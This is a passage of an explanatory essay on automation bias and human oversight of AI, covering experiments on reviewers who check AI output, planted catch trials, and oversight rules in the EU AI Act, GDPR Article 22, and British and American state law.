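People who spot an error may still let it pass if correcting it takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse-gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure for a particular year and type of emission, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

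This small additional task made people mark fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click, but accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have discouraged people from making corrections, whether or not the corrections were needed.

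Whether that is harmful depends on how often the machine is wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher rate than an office would accept. If errors were rare, most of the figures a checker saw would be correct, and a rule that discourages false overrides would do more for overall accuracy. It would still let more of the machine's errors through, which matters if those errors are serious. An employer who wants staff to catch errors should let a reviewer reject an output with one click and pass it to someone else to correct.

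The unusual error rate also affects another of the study's findings. People with a negative view of AI were more accurate than people with a favourable one because they missed fewer errors, and Beck and colleagues suggest taking attitudes into account when choosing reviewers. But more than half of the figures in the study were wrong, which favoured suspicion. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might do worse than people with a favourable view at checking a machine that is nearly always right.

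The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the others. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Beck and colleagues describe no signal like the red light in the life-support simulation, and someone who accepts three wrong figures without learning of the mistake has no new reason to doubt the rest.

People's knowledge mattered much more than these design features. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a figure and about 77% of those in which it had copied one from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

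### A nudge that marks the doubtful cases

A nudge changes how an interface presents a choice without restricting it. In an earlier trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, physicians scored 14 points lower when a language model's advice contained errors. Their *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tests a nudge designed for this problem. In the new randomised trial, 72 physicians, all trained in AI, evaluated six written cases alongside advice from a language model.

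According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the nudge has two parts. Physicians first learn the model's overall accuracy, which is meant to correct overestimates of its ability. Then, for each case, they see a colour indicating how much confidence the recommendation deserves. Unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt and the Loomis warnings, the colour varies from one recommendation to the next, so physicians can see where to focus their effort.

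As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets 10 of 100 diagnoses wrong and marks 20 diagnoses red, including eight of the wrong ones. A physician who checks only the red cases will find an error in two out of five, often enough to make checking seem worthwhile. But two errors remain among the 80 green cases, and the physician has less reason to look for them because they are marked green. The nudge would make those two errors more dangerous. Its value therefore depends on how well the colours separate right answers from wrong ones, and language models can express high confidence in wrong answers.

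The earlier experiment with meals gives some reason for caution, because people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. In the new trial, physicians in the nudge group receive both the colours and the general accuracy figure. This tests whether the combination works, but the results can't be attributed to either one alone. Testing each in a separate group would solve this.

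### Rewards, feedback and cognitive surrender

If people accept wrong answers because thinking is tiresome, paying them to be right should help. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested payment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* while studying "cognitive surrender", the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

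Participants could consult an AI assistant that was accurate on some puzzles and faulty on others. They did far better when it was accurate. The difference was 0.81 on Cohen's *h*, a standard measure for comparing two percentages, or about the gap between 70% and 31%. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after it had led them to a wrong answer.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes a second experiment, with 485 participants, in which a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy overall and people kept relying on the AI assistant. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The bonus and feedback changed how well people did overall, but the faulty AI still made them less accurate.

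This result is evidence against relying on feedback alone. Participants who trusted a wrong answer found out within seconds, much like the students who saw the red light, but a faulty AI could still mislead them. They may have concluded that the assistant was right often enough to be worth following. If so, "surrender" is a harsh word for some of what they did, since each puzzle was worth little and took effort to solve. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

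Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results in other studies. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and the bonus had no consistent effect. But in the maze experiments, the reward for a right answer affected how much people relied on the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who had seen an AI's answer were less willing to admit ignorance, and that paying for accuracy reduced this effect without removing it. That study's AI was designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect might be larger or smaller with a normal AI.

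One explanation for the mixed results is that payment makes people try harder, which helps only if effort can reveal the error. Almost anyone can solve the pen puzzle with a minute's thought, and anyone with enough patience can trace a route through a maze. But people can't tell that an emissions figure breaks a reporting rule they don't understand, however hard they try. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that the prize may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate anyone.

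### Why people miss what they rarely see

Airports have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A screener checking X-ray images of luggage may see thousands of harmless bags for each one that contains a weapon. Screeners have no machine recommendation to accept, but like people who supervise a reliable AI, they find it hard to keep looking for something that is rarely there.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, which were no harder to see when they were rarer. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

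People miss rare targets partly because they learn to stop searching sooner. If nearly every search finds nothing, a quick "no" is nearly always correct. They also need stronger evidence before saying "yes", which can be sensible. Suppose a blurred shape appears four times as often in bags with a weapon as in bags without one. If half of all bags hold a weapon, a bag with this shape has an 80% chance of holding one. If only one bag in 100 holds a weapon, the chance is about 4%, so a screener who let it through would usually be right.

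Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) objected that many of the misses happened because people who press "no" repeatedly sometimes press it again by mistake. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But in later experiments with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves, so accidental presses explain only part of the problem.

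The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Over nine months, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A busy clinic differs from a test session in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

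### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports use catch trials, which are planted targets that test whether the supervisor is still checking. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software displays a message that the threat was not real, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. If the screener misses it, the software displays a message that they missed a planted threat.

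Planting targets makes them more common, so a quick "no" is wrong more often. It also gives screeners feedback on misses, which they would otherwise almost never receive, and lets managers measure how many threats each screener catches. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found in experiments with simulated luggage that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people stay alert to rare ones afterwards, when there was no feedback.

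Figures from Wolfe's first experiment give a rough idea of the benefits and drawbacks of planting targets. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 images, ten of which show cancer, and misses 30% of the cancers. The clinic then adds 100 images with planted cancers, so 110 of 1,100 images, or one in ten, contain a target. If the miss rate falls to 16%, as it did for the volunteers, the radiologist finds between one and two more real cancers. But the radiologist also has to read 100 more images and will probably raise more false alarms, because people who expect targets say "yes" more readily. The extra work is smaller at an airport, where the fake weapon appears in a bag the screener has to inspect anyway.

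It is hard to measure how much the method improves the detection of real threats, because real bombs are so rare. Covert tests are the best substitute. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the country's airports had used projected threats for years. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they don't show how well screeners read X-ray images. But a screener who is good at spotting pictures from the software's library may still miss a device that looks like nothing in it.

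### Planted errors for people who review AI

An organisation could do the same with AI output by adding known errors to the work its reviewers check. Mitchell and colleagues include this among their remedies for people who supervise agents. Neely proposes it as a test for any executive who claims human oversight is working. He would use the results to set thresholds at which the machine must hand over the decision.

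Planted errors would be valuable for measurement alone, because they give a direct estimate of c, the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor catches. If a clerk catches 70 of 100 planted errors, c is probably between about 61% and 79% for errors of that kind. The office would also have to review a sample of her overrides to learn how often she changes correct outputs to wrong ones, since a clerk who knows about the planted errors may become too suspicious.

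Catch trials partly avoid Bainbridge's worry that operators would stop trusting a computer made to fail on purpose, because reviewers learn straight away that the error came from their employer, not the machine. For the same reason, reviewers may come to see checking as a way to pass tests. If the program errs on one invoice in 1,000 and the office adds 20 forged invoices to every 1,000 it processes, about 95% of the errors a clerk meets will be planted. She will stay alert only if she cannot tell planted errors from real ones.

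The more serious problem is that employers can plant only the kinds of error they know about. ACC, for example, could now plant claims in which the accident was too slight to have caused the injury, but it could not have done so before its checkers noticed the pattern. A planted error must also do no harm if the reviewer misses it, so an office needs a way to stop the forged invoice from being paid, and a coding agent must never run the dangerous command.

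Companies that pay people to label data online have long mixed in questions with known answers to identify careless workers. There is much less evidence on reviewers of AI output. In Anthropic's experiment with software testers, each session contained one planted dangerous command. This measured the testers' attention but could not show whether earlier planted commands would have improved it. The life-support experiment in which some students met an early failure came closer to testing this, but it lasted only a couple of hours.

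A better trial would randomly assign working reviewers to receive planted errors with feedback, planted errors without feedback, or no planted errors, and would run for several months. Independent experts would then recheck a large sample of the outputs each group approved. If reviewers who received planted errors only got better at catching planted errors, they would have approved as many real mistakes as those who received none.

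## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the legal duty to supervise

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing these systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and policing, or if they are part of products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. It will therefore cover many of the diagnostic tools and risk scores described earlier. Coding agents generally fall outside these groups, and cars have their own safety laws. The Act probably would not cover an averaging formula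 like Robodebt's either, because it excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

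Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks job applicants from their CVs, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. The system must enable her, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

| What Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the vendor tested it on few people with career breaks, and checks whether it ranks them all low |
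| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may start accepting the ranking without opening the CVs |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview someone the program ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the ranking while the vendor investigates a fault |

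The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a supervised autonomous system can comply. It also doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or require the overseer to have evidence that the machine lacks. The recruiter could have all five abilities and still have only 20 seconds per applicant. Her employer could be breaking the law, but only if a court or regulator decided that such oversight was not "effective".

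### Providers, deployers and the new dates

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

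Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the recruiter's workload, her training and whether her manager resents delays. Only the provider's duties mention automation bias, though they think a court could plausibly read the deployer's duty to provide training and support as covering it. The Act leaves this to interpretation.

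None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the core requirements did not change.

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. Providers can help show that they comply with the law by following a harmonised standard, which is one prepared at the Commission's request. The standards are late, and in October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed them up. DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft on human oversight in August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*,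 2026). The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, according to StandICT.eu's page on the standard, so it may do little about staff workloads at deployers.

The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming guidelines on risk management and quality management. Spain's AI authority has issued a guide to Article 14.

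### How would anyone prove automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, because the article requires effective oversight and a warning is not effective if it changes nothing. The experiments support their concern. Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after a briefing on over-reliance, so people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

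A breach of the duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the duty is effective only if someone can prove the breach. A single bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the program. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. Planted errors would give an expert better evidence than either of these.

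People may disagree about what counts as a mistake. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider defines fair selection as inviting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The program invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's definition. But an overseer could reasonably see no discrimination, because inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. EU discrimination law also does not depend on the provider's threshold.

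Article 14 also mentions over-reliance on a system's advice but not the opposite error, rejecting advice that is correct. A provider worried about a fine could design its system to make overseers suspicious of everything. They would then accept fewer machine errors but make more false overrides, and a false override can deprive an applicant of an interview just as a wrong ranking can. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted more false overrides to keep people in charge.

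### When a signature does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European rule that took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

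Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee signs it but routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and found that the company had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic.

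The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only an outline and said the rest was a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since lenders decided whom to accept.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had nobody to ask how the score was produced. The lender made the final decision but did not know, and SCHUFA knew but would not have had to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

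This test has a practical advantage over a duty of awareness, because nobody has to establish what the loan officer was thinking. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Even if an officer read every file and understood automation bias, the score could still be the decision.

The test also covers lenders who are right to rely on an accurate score, so the applicant can challenge the result under Article 22 even when the officer's reliance was sensible. The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly", which leaves room for dispute about lenders who sometimes depart from the score.

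Whether a reviewer reads the file can affect whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, but it does not change a system's classification under the AI Act. The AI Act requires the provider to make real oversight possible and the deployer to assign it to someone able to do it. Both laws can apply to one decision, so an employer whose recruiter signs everything without reading it might break the AI Act's oversight rules and also owe applicants their rights under Article 22.

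*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and choose safeguards accordingly. The report offers this as practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain and American states

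Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so an official who simply approves whatever the system produces would not change its status. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

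The British law has a stricter test for human involvement but allows more automated decisions. It keeps the general ban mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate most other significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but ministers can make regulations about which kinds qualify. It has the same weakness as the American military's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", because both depend heavily on how one adjective is interpreted.

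California's privacy regulations, completed in 2025, are more specific. A business is exempt from the rules on automated decisions only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The second condition matters most, because it requires evidence beyond the machine's answer. But a business could easily document all three without showing that its reviewers catch errors. The students in the life-support simulation who opened every reading and still accepted a false diagnosis would have come close to meeting all three conditions.

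Other states have focused on their own agencies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that include inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and requirements for human review. Spatola calls them real progress but warns against confusing "human presence with human judgment". In his research, systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and those people later missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

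Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, focused on giving people an opportunity to appeal adverse decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, with human review if technically feasible. Someone who appeals has a reason to look for the mistake, which a routine reviewer may not have.

### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In Skitka's study, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, so a second person may add little.

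Her experiment does not settle the matter, because the students in each pair sat together and only one of them pressed the buttons. Two people who check a face without seeing each other's answers could do much better. Let m be the chance that each checker accepts a false match, and r the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 if these are independent to 1 if both always accept the same false matches. Then:

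chance that both accept a false match = m² + r·m(1 − m)

Suppose each checker accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%. That rises to 19.5% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 30% if the second checker copies the first. Two checkers also reject more true matches than one does. If each wrongly rejects 5% and their errors are independent, together they will reject almost 10%.

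The benefit of a second checker therefore depends on the two working separately, and even then the same blurred photograph may mislead both. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, says that one of the two may be the person operating the system and that automatically logging their verifications could be enough. Such a log can't show whether the second person had already heard the first one's answer before clicking "confirm".

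The requirement for two checks does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

### Do overseers correct a discriminatory AI?

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did a timed arithmetic task and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would perform well.

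They then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third received no AI recommendations. Another third received them from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

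The warning made no apparent difference. In a separate summary of the results, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased. Participants tended to favour women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

An agreement rate of 55% is low, since someone choosing at random would agree with the AI half the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But this general reluctance did not protect applicants, because the professionals were no more reluctant to follow the AI when it discriminated.

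The experiment may exaggerate how poorly overseers would do if discrimination were their main concern. Participants were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely. The generic AI was also more accurate on the data used to build it, so a recruiter who corrected its discrimination could expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Some of the failure may therefore come from incentives that an employer could change, though real employers often reward staff similarly.

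The study tests knowledge of the AI's bias rather than knowledge of automation bias. Knowledge of the AI's bias falls under the first of the five abilities in Article 14. The study is still evidence against relying on disclosure. The Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in 2025 that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and hoped the findings would inform the standards for the Act.

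### Green's case for proving that oversight works

Ben Green made the most thorough case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some gave an official the final decision, and some required the official's contribution to be meaningful.

His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can add errors and discrimination. His second objection is that lawmakers' misplaced faith in human oversight helps agencies adopt dubious tools. An agency can answer its critics by promising that a person will check every decision, which makes the tool acceptable without improving it. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official,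 who becomes a moral crumple zone.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the evidence showed that officials could not catch the algorithm's mistakes, the agency could no longer offer their presence as a safeguard.

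Walter (2023) similarly argued in a policy brief on the draft AI Act that the law should use human overseers only where they have proved effective. The Commission's 2021 draft already mentioned automation bias, so he overstated his complaint that the Act ignored human error in supervision. But mentioning the bias falls far short of requiring evidence that oversight works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

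The final Act contains only a weak version of this idea. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they don't have to show that the oversight catches errors.

Green's proposal also has difficulties. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, the staff in a trial before launch may do better than their successors, so the agency would have to repeat the test, perhaps with planted errors. For risk scores, it may also be impossible to tell which decisions were correct. And if the existing human decisions are bad, they will continue to harm people while the agency gathers evidence. These are reasons to keep testing after launch and to compare the results with current practice, but they do not justify relying on a safeguard that nobody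 has tested.

### Review as a right to be heard

Human review has purposes other than catching the machine's errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act and fairness, also connects oversight with accountability and empathy. Someone refused a benefit may want an official to listen, give reasons and take responsibility for the decision, even if it stays the same. An experiment that counts errors cannot measure the value of being treated this way, and Green's evidence that officials are poor monitors does not show that such treatment is worthless.

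Review at a person's request can also find more errors than routine supervision does. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the people wrongly refused complain, along with 2% of the others, the official receives 44 complaints, 25 of which are justified. More than half of these cases need correcting, compared with one in 20 of all refusals, so checking them is worth the effort. The claimant may also bring evidence the system never had, such as a payslip or a medical letter, which gives the official grounds for disagreeing with it.

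The AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is in use. For most of these systems, Article 86 also lets anyone seriously affected by a resulting decision ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. Together with the right to contest a decision under the GDPR, these rules give people a way to get errors corrected without relying on an official's constant vigilance.

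But in the example, 25 people with a good case never complain, and they may be the ones least able to. People who receive a mistaken approval have no reason to object. A wrongly refused claimant may lose their home before the review. An official who sees the machine's answer before hearing the claimant may also defer to it again.

Robodebt shows how an organisation can make the right to dispute a decision nearly useless. People could dispute their debts, but they had to find the evidence themselves. When one of them won at the tribunal, the department kept using income averaging to calculate everyone else's debts.
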